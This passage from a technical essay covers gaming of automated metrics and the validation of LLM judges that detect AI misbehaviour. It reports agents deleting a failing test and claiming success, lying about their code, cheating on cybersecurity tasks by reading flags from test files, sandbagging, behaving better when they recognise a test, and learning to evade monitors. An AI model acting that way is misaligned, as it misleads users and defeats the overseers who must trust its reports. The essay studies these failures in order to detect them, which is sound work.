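Developers usually combine PESQ with other training goals, which might prevent such absurd results. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two recent noise-removal systems. Twelve audio experts compared pairs of outputs without knowing which version had produced each.

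For one system, the researchers compared versions trained with no PESQ term, a moderate one and a strong one. These are the scores on recordings similar to the training data, with the listeners' overall preference in the last row:

| | No PESQ term | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio (decibels) | 19.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
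| Strength of listeners' preference | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.095 |

The last row implies that listeners would choose the version with no PESQ term over the moderate one about 59% of the time, and over the strong one about 85% of the time. PESQ ranked the three in the opposite order. On familiar recordings, listeners found the version without PESQ and the moderate one about equally good, but on unfamiliar recordings they more clearly preferred the version without PESQ.

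Listeners also preferred the second system when it was trained without its PESQ term (p = 0.03). That system learned from a network that predicts PESQ, and on unfamiliar recordings, training with the term even lowered its PESQ score, from 2.21 to 2.16.

### Sharpening a video to raise VMAF

VMAF, a full-reference video metric from Netflix, uses a program trained on human ratings to combine several simpler measurements into a score that normally runs from 0 to 100. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues raised one clip's VMAF from 68 to 74 by adjusting its contrast before compression, while its SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

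Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains the cause. One of VMAF's components estimates a gain for each small region of the picture:

gain = (covariance of original and copy) / (variance of original)

Compression usually removes detail and makes the gain less than 1. Increasing the contrast by half makes the gain 1.5, and the component can then score the copy above a perfect reproduction of the original. Added contrast also raises the score of another component. This can be reasonable, since viewers sometimes like a sharper picture, but VMAF keeps rewarding sharpening after the picture has become too sharp.

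Netflix responded with a variant called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which limits the gain to 1. Li's memo gives these scores for one video frame, without the usual cap at 100:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast increased by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by an encoder tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

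The two metrics rank the encoder settings in the last two rows differently. Someone choosing an encoder for its compression alone would want the NEG result.

NEG has two drawbacks. Ordinary videos typically score 1 to 3 points lower with NEG than with VMAF, so users cannot compare new NEG scores with old VMAF scores. NEG also does not raise the score for enhancement that viewers like. Its correlation with human ratings was essentially unchanged in two collections of compressed video, but those collections did not test enhancement.

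A year later, in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) used an automated search to tune several kinds of video processing, raising VMAF by up to 218.8% and NEG by up to 23.6%. In a test of six videos with 114 viewers, processing raised VMAF by an average of 46%, but viewers preferred the original in about 58% of direct comparisons. They did like one form of tone mapping, so VMAF's higher scores for enhanced video were partly justified.

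Bampis, Li and colleagues announced a new version of the metric in *VMAF v1* (June 2026). NEG is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*.

### Maximum differentiation

Training a system against a metric is an expensive way to discover its faults. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed a more direct method in 2008, the maximum differentiation competition. It sets two metrics against each other and asks people to judge only the images on which the metrics disagree most:

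1. Start with an original image and a damaged copy.
2. Hold the first metric's score fixed, and adjust the copy's pixels until the second metric's score is as high as possible.
3. Repeat the search to make the second metric's score as low as possible.
4. Ask people which of the two resulting images is better.
5. Swap the roles of the metrics and do it all again.

If people see a clear difference between two images with the same score on the fixed metric, that metric fails to measure the difference. If they see no difference, or prefer the image that the other metric scored lower, the other metric is wrong.

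The four-pixel strip from the first section (100, 120, 140, 160) illustrates this. With MSE fixed at 400, the brighter copy has the highest possible SSIM, 0.99. The lowest possible SSIM is 0.29, for a copy with values of about 127, 129, 131 and 133. That copy is almost uniformly grey and has lost most of the ramp, so people would presumably choose the brighter one. This would count against MSE, which gives both copies the same score.

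In the other round, SSIM stays fixed. The jagged copy from the first section and a very dark copy, with values of 15, 35, 55 and 75, both have an SSIM of 0.62, but their MSEs are 400 and 7,225. People might prefer the dark copy because it keeps the smooth ramp, or the jagged one because its brightness is right. Only a viewing test can show which they prefer. A few such pairs can be more informative than hundreds on which the metrics agree.

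The method finds faults in a metric but doesn't measure how common they are. A metric can lose on an extreme pair and still work well for ordinary compression. Such a loss matters more if developers plan to optimise against the metric, because training may lead to the same extremes.

Developers cannot adjust text in tiny steps as they can pixels, but they can search a large pool of answers for pairs that one LLM judge scores equally and another scores very differently. For example, they could search 10,000 chatbot answers for such pairs and ask people to compare the answers in each pair.

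### Image generators trained on automated scores

Image generators now undergo the same kind of training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for high-scoring outputs. In separate experiments, the reward came from GenEval, the object-checking benchmark, and from PickScore, which predicts people's preferences.

Training raised the generator's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. By the estimate in the previous section, GenEval rejects about 17% of correct images, so we would expect even a perfect generator to score only about 83%. The generator therefore probably learned both to follow prompts better and to draw objects in ways that GenEval's detector recognises easily, for instance without overlaps. Such images may be good, but the score no longer estimates how often the generator succeeds.

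Liu and colleagues reported little loss of quality or variety when they penalised the generator for moving too far from its original version. Without this penalty, training on PickScore made the images for a given prompt nearly identical. PickScore rates one image at a time, so it cannot detect this loss of variety.

### Reward over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between answers to score new ones. Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a language model is optimised against such a score. Human labels for every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They used its choices between answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

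They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. They measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

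best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. For best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
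| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at it would not notice the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

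Later researchers found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

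Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved this limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow at most 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about 37%. The useful amount of optimisation, measured by K, also grows slowly, from about 5.3 to 9.9.

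Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons supported the slow growth. In the main test, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for one based on ln M and 80.3% for one based on √M. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general pattern. The gold standard was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, so neither study measured the point at which people would begin to dislike the results.

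### When a second metric shares the fault

A common defence is to keep a second metric out of training and watch for when its scores stop improving. Scoring the PESQetarian with POLQA would have exposed it. But this defence works only if the two metrics make different errors.

Return to the metric that selects the best of 1,000 outputs, without the rare fault. Suppose a second metric has errors of the same size:

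| | Score used for selection | Second metric's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% of the error variance is shared | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

A second metric estimates the true quality correctly on average if its errors are unrelated to those of the optimised metric, but it seems to confirm the exaggerated score if the two share most of their error.

Speech researchers often report three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, alongside PESQ. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues calculated that PESQ, one of the inputs to these scores, accounts for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance, respectively. Improving on all four is therefore much closer to passing one test than four. POLQA is more independent, but even it scored the version with a moderate PESQ term slightly higher than the one listeners liked best.

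In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) looked for metrics that can detect this kind of gaming. They trained small networks to alter images before JPEG compression to raise their scores on a chosen metric, and 531 people compared the results with normally compressed images. The altered image scored higher on VIF, a metric also used within VMAF, in 76.3% of cases, while people preferred it in 1.3%.

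PSNR and SSIM detected the alterations best. DISTS did not detect when a network had exploited LPIPS, possibly because both metrics rely on similar neural networks. A metric that predicts human ratings poorly can therefore still be useful for flagging problems. PSNR would also flag many real improvements, so a person should check flagged images instead of the system rejecting them automatically.

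A second language model used to check an LLM judge may share the judge's bias toward a confident tone or a tidy layout. Checks that differ more from the judge include running tests on code, comparing factual answers with a reference, and tracking answer length. Some LLM judges have given high scores to empty answers or to the same answer given to every question, so developers should also test the judge on a few of these before training begins.

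Combining several reward models into one score has the same limitation. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but one of the papers they cite says in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. A developer who repeatedly chooses the training run that scores best on the second metric is also optimising against that metric, and will need a new one.

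### When to stop, and when to collect new labels

Developers can also limit optimisation by choosing from fewer answers, stopping training early or penalising KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. It gave a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings, and the penalty does seem to have helped in *Flow-GRPO*.

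KL limits also don't transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a limit that is safe for one may be too strict or too loose for the other.

No limit is safe in itself, because the proxy's score doesn't show where the peak is. The most direct solution is to save versions of the system during training and ask people to compare each with the original. Suppose they compare 200 pairs of answers for each version:

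| Saved version | Average judge score (out of 10) | People prefer it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | |
| 1 | 7.0 | 61% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 58% |

The judge gives version 3 the highest score, but people seem to prefer version 2. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the fall from 66% to 58% could be due to chance. Before choosing, the developer should ask people to compare versions 2 and 3 directly. These checks should use typical answers, to measure overall quality, and some of the highest-scoring ones, which are most likely to exploit the judge's faults.

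Developers can then use the new labels to retrain the judge or reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model between them, the gold score rises by a further β × d × ln k. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 1.4. This estimate is calculated, not measured, and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

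Each repair needs its own test. Blocking the click did not stop the PESQetarian's other trick, and within about a year researchers had found ways to inflate NEG. After retraining a judge, a developer should therefore optimise a system against it again and have people examine the highest-scoring outputs. This works only for faults that people can notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from the same camera angle would only have reinforced this behaviour.

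## Validating automated judges of harm, honesty and misaligned behaviour

A listening panel can't be wrong about how a recording sounds to its listeners, because that is what the panel measures. Whether an AI agent deceived its user depends instead on what the agent did and what it told the user, so every member of a panel can get it wrong.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of software tests. The agent failed to convert one test, deleted it, and reported the conversion as complete, with a tick. Someone who read only the final message would probably have rated it highly, because the deletion was visible only in the agent's earlier steps.

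### Raters who believe a false answer

A human checker can make the same mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, in November 2026 on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. An automated grader marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had lied about numbers in its own code, and that the difference between the real and stated numbers changed what the solution did.

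If those first impressions had become the reference ratings, correct flags would have counted as false alarms. A developer might then have adjusted the grader to accept the same explanations.

The best reply is that the same person reached the right answer after comparing the explanation with the code. Human judgement can still be the standard if people have the evidence and enough time to use it, but this makes each label slow to produce. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewing a single customer-service conversation took about 24 to 36 minutes.

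Reviewers can't settle every case, even with more time. When an agent reports a wrong result, the transcript may be consistent with either a lie or a mistake. Reviewers need a way to record that more than one label is reasonable, as in the earlier section on human ratings.

### Rare behaviour

Zhang's team examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. When misrepresentation is this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they did for the coding agent in the section on error rates. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) but raised about three false alarms for every two correct flags.

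A low count from a quick audit is also weak evidence that a behaviour is rare, because the count depends on how hard people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit that individually examined 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a benchmark of such tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and logs, so the gap doesn't measure how many cases the earlier ones missed.

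The earlier remedy of choosing transcripts likely to contain violations and weighting the results works only if the selection method can find the violations the judge misses.

### Models that recognise a test

A speech codec processes a test recording as it would any other, but an AI agent may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In one of peralice's tests, adding a sentence to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the comparison used a single, unusually obvious cue.

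In such a test, the judge could be right about every transcript and the 7% could still be weak evidence about ordinary use, so validating a judge doesn't validate the test that produced the transcripts.

One remedy is to run the judge on records of real work, as Zhang's team did, because these contain no test to recognise. Another is to repeat a test with and without cues that it is a test. A large difference between the two versions would show that the model responds to the cues, but a small one is less informative, since the model may have recognised the test both times.

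Asking the model is a poor substitute for either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested in July 2026 cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If the judge and the judged model come from the same company or learned from similar text, the judge might accept excuses that the other model has learned to give. Self-preference, discussed in the section on CLIPScore, is one form of this problem. There is less evidence about shared blind spots for deception, but in the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues, two related judges disagreed with people in the same way.

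The August 2026 study used 242 conversations between customers and automated voice agents, 120 about retail orders and 122 about telecom problems. Three trained annotators scored every conversation, and so did two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. These are the average telecom scores on four measures, where 1 is the best result:

| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task in few turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
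| Asking for clarification when needed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Asking for confirmation when safety requires it | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Taking irreversible actions only after confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The two judges' scores were close to human scores on the first two measures but far from them on the two safety measures. A developer who checked GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 would have found near-perfect agreement on irreversible actions. The human column comes from one annotator, but the other two annotators gave average scores of at least 0.79 on irreversible actions.

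People were more lenient than the judges on safety. They gave higher scores, and by Singh and colleagues' definitions a high score means that the agent behaved safely. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe people as stricter. The disagreement could mean that the judges raised many false alarms or that all three people overlooked serious failures.

The most likely cause is an unclear rubric. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe action is often to transfer the call to a human. The judges sometimes credited the agent for transferring the call and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished.

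The study is a weak guide to how often a judge is wrong. It measures agreement on averages, so we can't tell whether people and judges identified the same conversations as unsafe. Some of the human averages are also impossible under the stated definitions. The share of necessary clarifications that the agent requested can't exceed 1, but two annotators' averages reached 1.13. Checking the call logs for a confirmation before each cancellation or charge would settle the disagreement better than adding more raters.

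Judges from different developers may make different mistakes. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a comparison of judges on 2,904 records of AI agents' work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe scores, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models more conservative ones. A threshold chosen for one judge may therefore be wrong for another. Judges from different developers can still share an error if they follow the same unclear rubric.

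### What the developers of alignment tests report

Anthropic's Petri and Bloom are open-source tools that automate alignment tests. In both, one model interacts with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. When Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025, it reported comparing the scores of 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (Spearman correlation of 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

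That is a useful first check, but 40 transcripts leave a lot of uncertainty. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the higher correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. A correlation also doesn't show how many serious cases the judge missed.

Anthropic also tested Bloom on models instructed to show ten unusual behaviours. Bloom distinguished these models from the ordinary model for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but a manual review of the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so the apparent failure came from a faulty test case.

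Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that made cheating easy, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. To detect cheating, they used an LLM judge, tests hidden from the agents, and a program that flagged changes to the test files. They compared these methods with human review and with one another.

The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This is encouraging for judging cheating in code, where the evidence is usually visible in the text the judge reads. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous cases, where people also disagree about the right label.

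### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

The tracker's front page doesn't describe how Gray Swan decides that a run counts as cheating, or how often that decision matches a human review, but it links to a separate methodology page. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The article gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Such intervals usually reflect variation between runs, and grader errors would add to the uncertainty.

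The grader flagged 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.8% of them. But the published rate doesn't show how many cases the grader missed. If it caught only half, Astra's true rate would be about 1.6%. Modest grading errors can't explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a rate of 62.8%, but they could change the order of models a few points apart.

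Gray Swan's cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are both 4.1%, but another benchmark, peralice, reports about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and may define cheating differently, so each result could be right for its own tasks. A reader choosing between the two models needs to know what each benchmark counts as cheating.

Some scenarios may hardly need a judge. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using. A short program can check whether the item still exists.

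### Expert review and checks of the outcome

When ordinary ratings are unreliable, developers can give trained reviewers the full record and settle their disagreements systematically. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed example from Meta. Meta's judge assesses relevance, meaning whether posts on the social network Threads match what a user asked to see, but the procedure would also suit a safety judge.

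They finalized every part of the judge before the audit, then sampled 300 pairs of requests and posts: 90 that the judge had called irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant. Three people who did not know the judge's verdict rated each pair. If they disagreed and the evidence was sufficient, another rater decided the case.

People confirmed 94.4% of the judge's "relevant" verdicts, with a confidence interval of 88.8% to 98.9%. But the first three raters were unanimous on only 118 of the 296 pairs in the final analysis, so one person's rating decided the label for the other 178. For a safety judge, it would be better for reviewers to discuss each disputed case, write down the evidence and keep "cannot tell" as an option.

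Running a program can replace some of this work. If an agent claims that all the tests pass, a reviewer can run the tests. But a correct outcome doesn't prove good behaviour. In the cybersecurity tasks that Kouremetis describes, an agent passes by submitting a secret piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some found published solutions online or read the flag from the test's own files. The program accurately checked whether each flag was correct, but not how the agent had obtained it.

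Detecting deception requires a similar combination of checks. Running the tests establishes whether the agent's claim was true, and the transcript shows whether the agent had seen evidence to the contrary. Neither is enough alone, since an agent can sincerely repeat a false result from a faulty tool.

### Planting the behaviour on purpose

A tester can avoid the problem of finding the truth by creating it. Speech engineers do something similar when they include recordings with a known amount of noise in a listening test. One ITU method, the modulated noise reference unit, calculates each sample of the damaged recording as follows:

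damaged sample = clean sample × (1 + 10^(−Q/20) × random number)

The random numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Q is measured in decibels. At Q = 20 the noise has about 10% of the speech's amplitude, and at Q = 10 about 32%. Any laboratory can produce the same damage, and competent listeners should rate the recording at Q = 10 lower.

Apollo Research planted failures, such as exposed passwords, ignored instructions and unwanted deletions, in records of AI coding sessions. Because the tester knows what was inserted, the test doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing it. Other researchers instruct or train a model to misbehave, so the misbehaviour shapes the whole transcript instead of being added to a finished record.

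Planted deception has no unit like Q that would make one laboratory's "subtle" lie equal to another's, though a tester can make a lie more frequent or put more steps between the lie and the evidence against it. In the study that OpenTools describes, auditors detected 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). All the sandbagging cases were synthetic, and planted cases may not resemble natural ones, so the detection rate for natural sandbagging is unknown.

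The scenarios can be faulty too. The dataset in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* has 8,993 model-written tasks, some meant to allow cheating and others meant to prevent it. A human check found that 88% of the tasks meant to allow cheating reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of those meant to prevent it did. A tester who used the latter as examples of honest behaviour without checking them could mislabel many of them.

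Artificial noise doesn't sound much like the faults of a neural codec, but it is still useful for checking that listeners are paying attention and using the scale sensibly. Planted behaviour can be a similar basic check on a judge, even if it doesn't closely resemble natural behaviour. A judge isn't ready for use if it misses obvious planted lies, and even if it catches them, it still needs a test on natural cases.

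Testers can measure how closely planted cases resemble natural ones by asking reviewers to tell them apart, as in the real-or-fake design from the section on human ratings. They should also compare the judge's results on the two groups. If a judge catches 57 of 60 planted lies but 21 of 30 natural ones, its sensitivity is 95% on planted lies and 70% on natural ones. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the natural cases include only those that somebody found.

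### Tests without reliable labels

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a way to check a language model's labels when nobody has trustworthy ones to compare them with. The idea is that a good label should contain enough information to recreate a text like the original. Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as "negative". The method then makes three checks:

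1. **Backtranslation:** The model writes new passages that are meant to be negative, then labels them. Hansen requires at least 90% of them to get the label "negative".
2. **Separation:** The model also writes positive and neutral passages. These must not be too similar to the negative ones.
3. **Validation:** The original must be about as similar to the new negative passages as those are to one another.

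An embedding model measures the similarity. The bank passage passed all three checks, the last one narrowly, with a similarity of 0.623 against a minimum of 0.620.

The checks exposed some bad labels. When Hansen used five levels of sentiment instead of three, the model called a news item "mostly negative". But of the passages it wrote to be mostly negative, it gave only 7% that label. The third check also rejected a false claim that the bank passage discussed investments, but it rejected a correct topic label for another passage.

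Hansen then applied the method to sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Labels passed in 82% of cases where people had fully agreed and 68% where they had agreed less. Some labels passed although people had chosen "neutral", and Hansen argues that the model had detected information relevant to share prices that people overlooked. That may be true, but the same model had written the test passages, so if it misinterpreted "neutral", the same error could have affected every step.

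Hansen acknowledges that errors in labelling and writing could cancel out, but considers this very unlikely because the two would have to match exactly. A match seems more likely when the same model does both. Suppose a judge wrongly treats cautious wording as deceptive. When asked to write deceptive messages, it would write cautious ones and then label them deceptive. An honest but cautious message would resemble them, so the wrong label could pass all three checks.

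Deception raises a second difficulty. If an agent reports "All 40 tests pass" just after seeing three fail, its message is identical to an honest one, so the separation check would fail. Including the test log would help only if the embedding model gave enough weight to one changed line. Hansen also notes that a model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it. A model might likewise refuse to write a convincing deception.

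The backtranslation check is still useful for testing definitions and takes little effort. If a judge can't correctly label the examples of "slightly misleading" messages it wrote itself, the rubric needs fewer or clearer categories. Passing the checks isn't enough to trust a judge with safety decisions.

### A validation plan for a judge of deception

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts from its coding agent and wants an LLM judge to find the ones where the agent deceived the user.

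The company could count a transcript as deceptive if the agent tells the user something it has already seen to be false, and the falsehood could affect what the user does. Reviewers can apply this definition without guessing the agent's motives. It includes the deleted test in Zhang's example and excludes a sincere report based on a faulty tool. Two reviewers should try the definition on about 50 transcripts and rewrite it wherever they disagree.

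The company develops the judge on transcripts that are not in the test, then leaves every part of it, including the parser, unchanged until the test is over.

**Reviewers need a way to find true cases without relying on the judge.** If they read only the transcripts the judge flags, they will never find a case it missed. NIST, the US standards agency, found it useful to begin its search for cheating with "overzealous" reviewer models, which flag too much, and then remove the false alarms by hand. The company could instruct another developer's model to flag every doubtful claim. It could also write a program that flags every session in which the agent reported success after a failed test or deleted a test file.

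Two qualified reviewers read and label each candidate independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. They have the full record and can run the code. A third person leads a discussion of their disagreements, and the company reports the unresolved cases separately.

The company wants to show that the judge misses fewer than 5% of true cases. If the miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of catching all of n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.9% for 59. So if the judge catches all 59 true cases in a test, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

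A good judge can easily fail this test. With a true miss rate of 1%, it has a 55% chance of catching all 59. Using more cases and allowing a few misses makes the test fairer:

| Misses allowed | True cases needed | Chance that a judge with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The company must choose the row before it sees the results. If it adds cases after each failure until the judge passes, the actual confidence level will be lower than 95%. The cases must also be independent, because twenty false reports caused by the same bug are closer to one case than to twenty.

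If 2% of sessions are deceptive, a random sample would need about 2,950 transcripts to contain 59 deceptive ones. At half an hour each, reading them would take one person 1,475 hours, or about 37 working weeks. The detectors that flag too much reduce this work, but they probably find the easier cases, so the 5% limit applies only to the kinds of deception they can detect.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the transcripts that neither the judge nor any other detector flagged. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts were flagged, 150 of those are deceptive, and the judge caught all 150. If reviewers read 300 of the other 9,000 and find no deception, there could still be nearly 90 deceptive transcripts among the 9,000, at 95% confidence. The judge might then have caught only 150 of about 240, or 63%. Reading 3,000 without finding any would reduce the possible number of hidden cases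 to about seven. This is the most expensive part of the plan, and a company that can't afford it should say that its miss rate covers only cases that the judge or another detector flagged.

To show that the judge flags fewer than 1% of honest transcripts, the company needs to run it on 299 randomly chosen honest transcripts and get no flags. Even a 1% rate would produce about 98 false alarms among 9,800 honest transcripts, so reviewers would need time to read them.

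The company should plant examples of the kinds of deception that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as an agent hiding that it has disabled a security check. It should report the results on these planted cases separately and not count the cases among the 59.

**Decide when to test again.** The company should repeat the validation in these cases:

- It changes any part of the judge, or the provider updates the model.
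- It changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.
- The share of flagged transcripts moves sharply without a known cause.
- A user or reviewer finds a kind of deception that the judge missed.
- It uses the judge's verdicts to train the agent.

The last case matters most, because the agent may learn to avoid the judge rather than to be honest. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. The old 59 cases would not reveal this, so the company would need new cases from the trained agent, again found without the judge.

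Changing the prompt can also change how a model cheats. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings against cheating to the prompt, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. A judge validated only on cheating by web search could have missed much of it.
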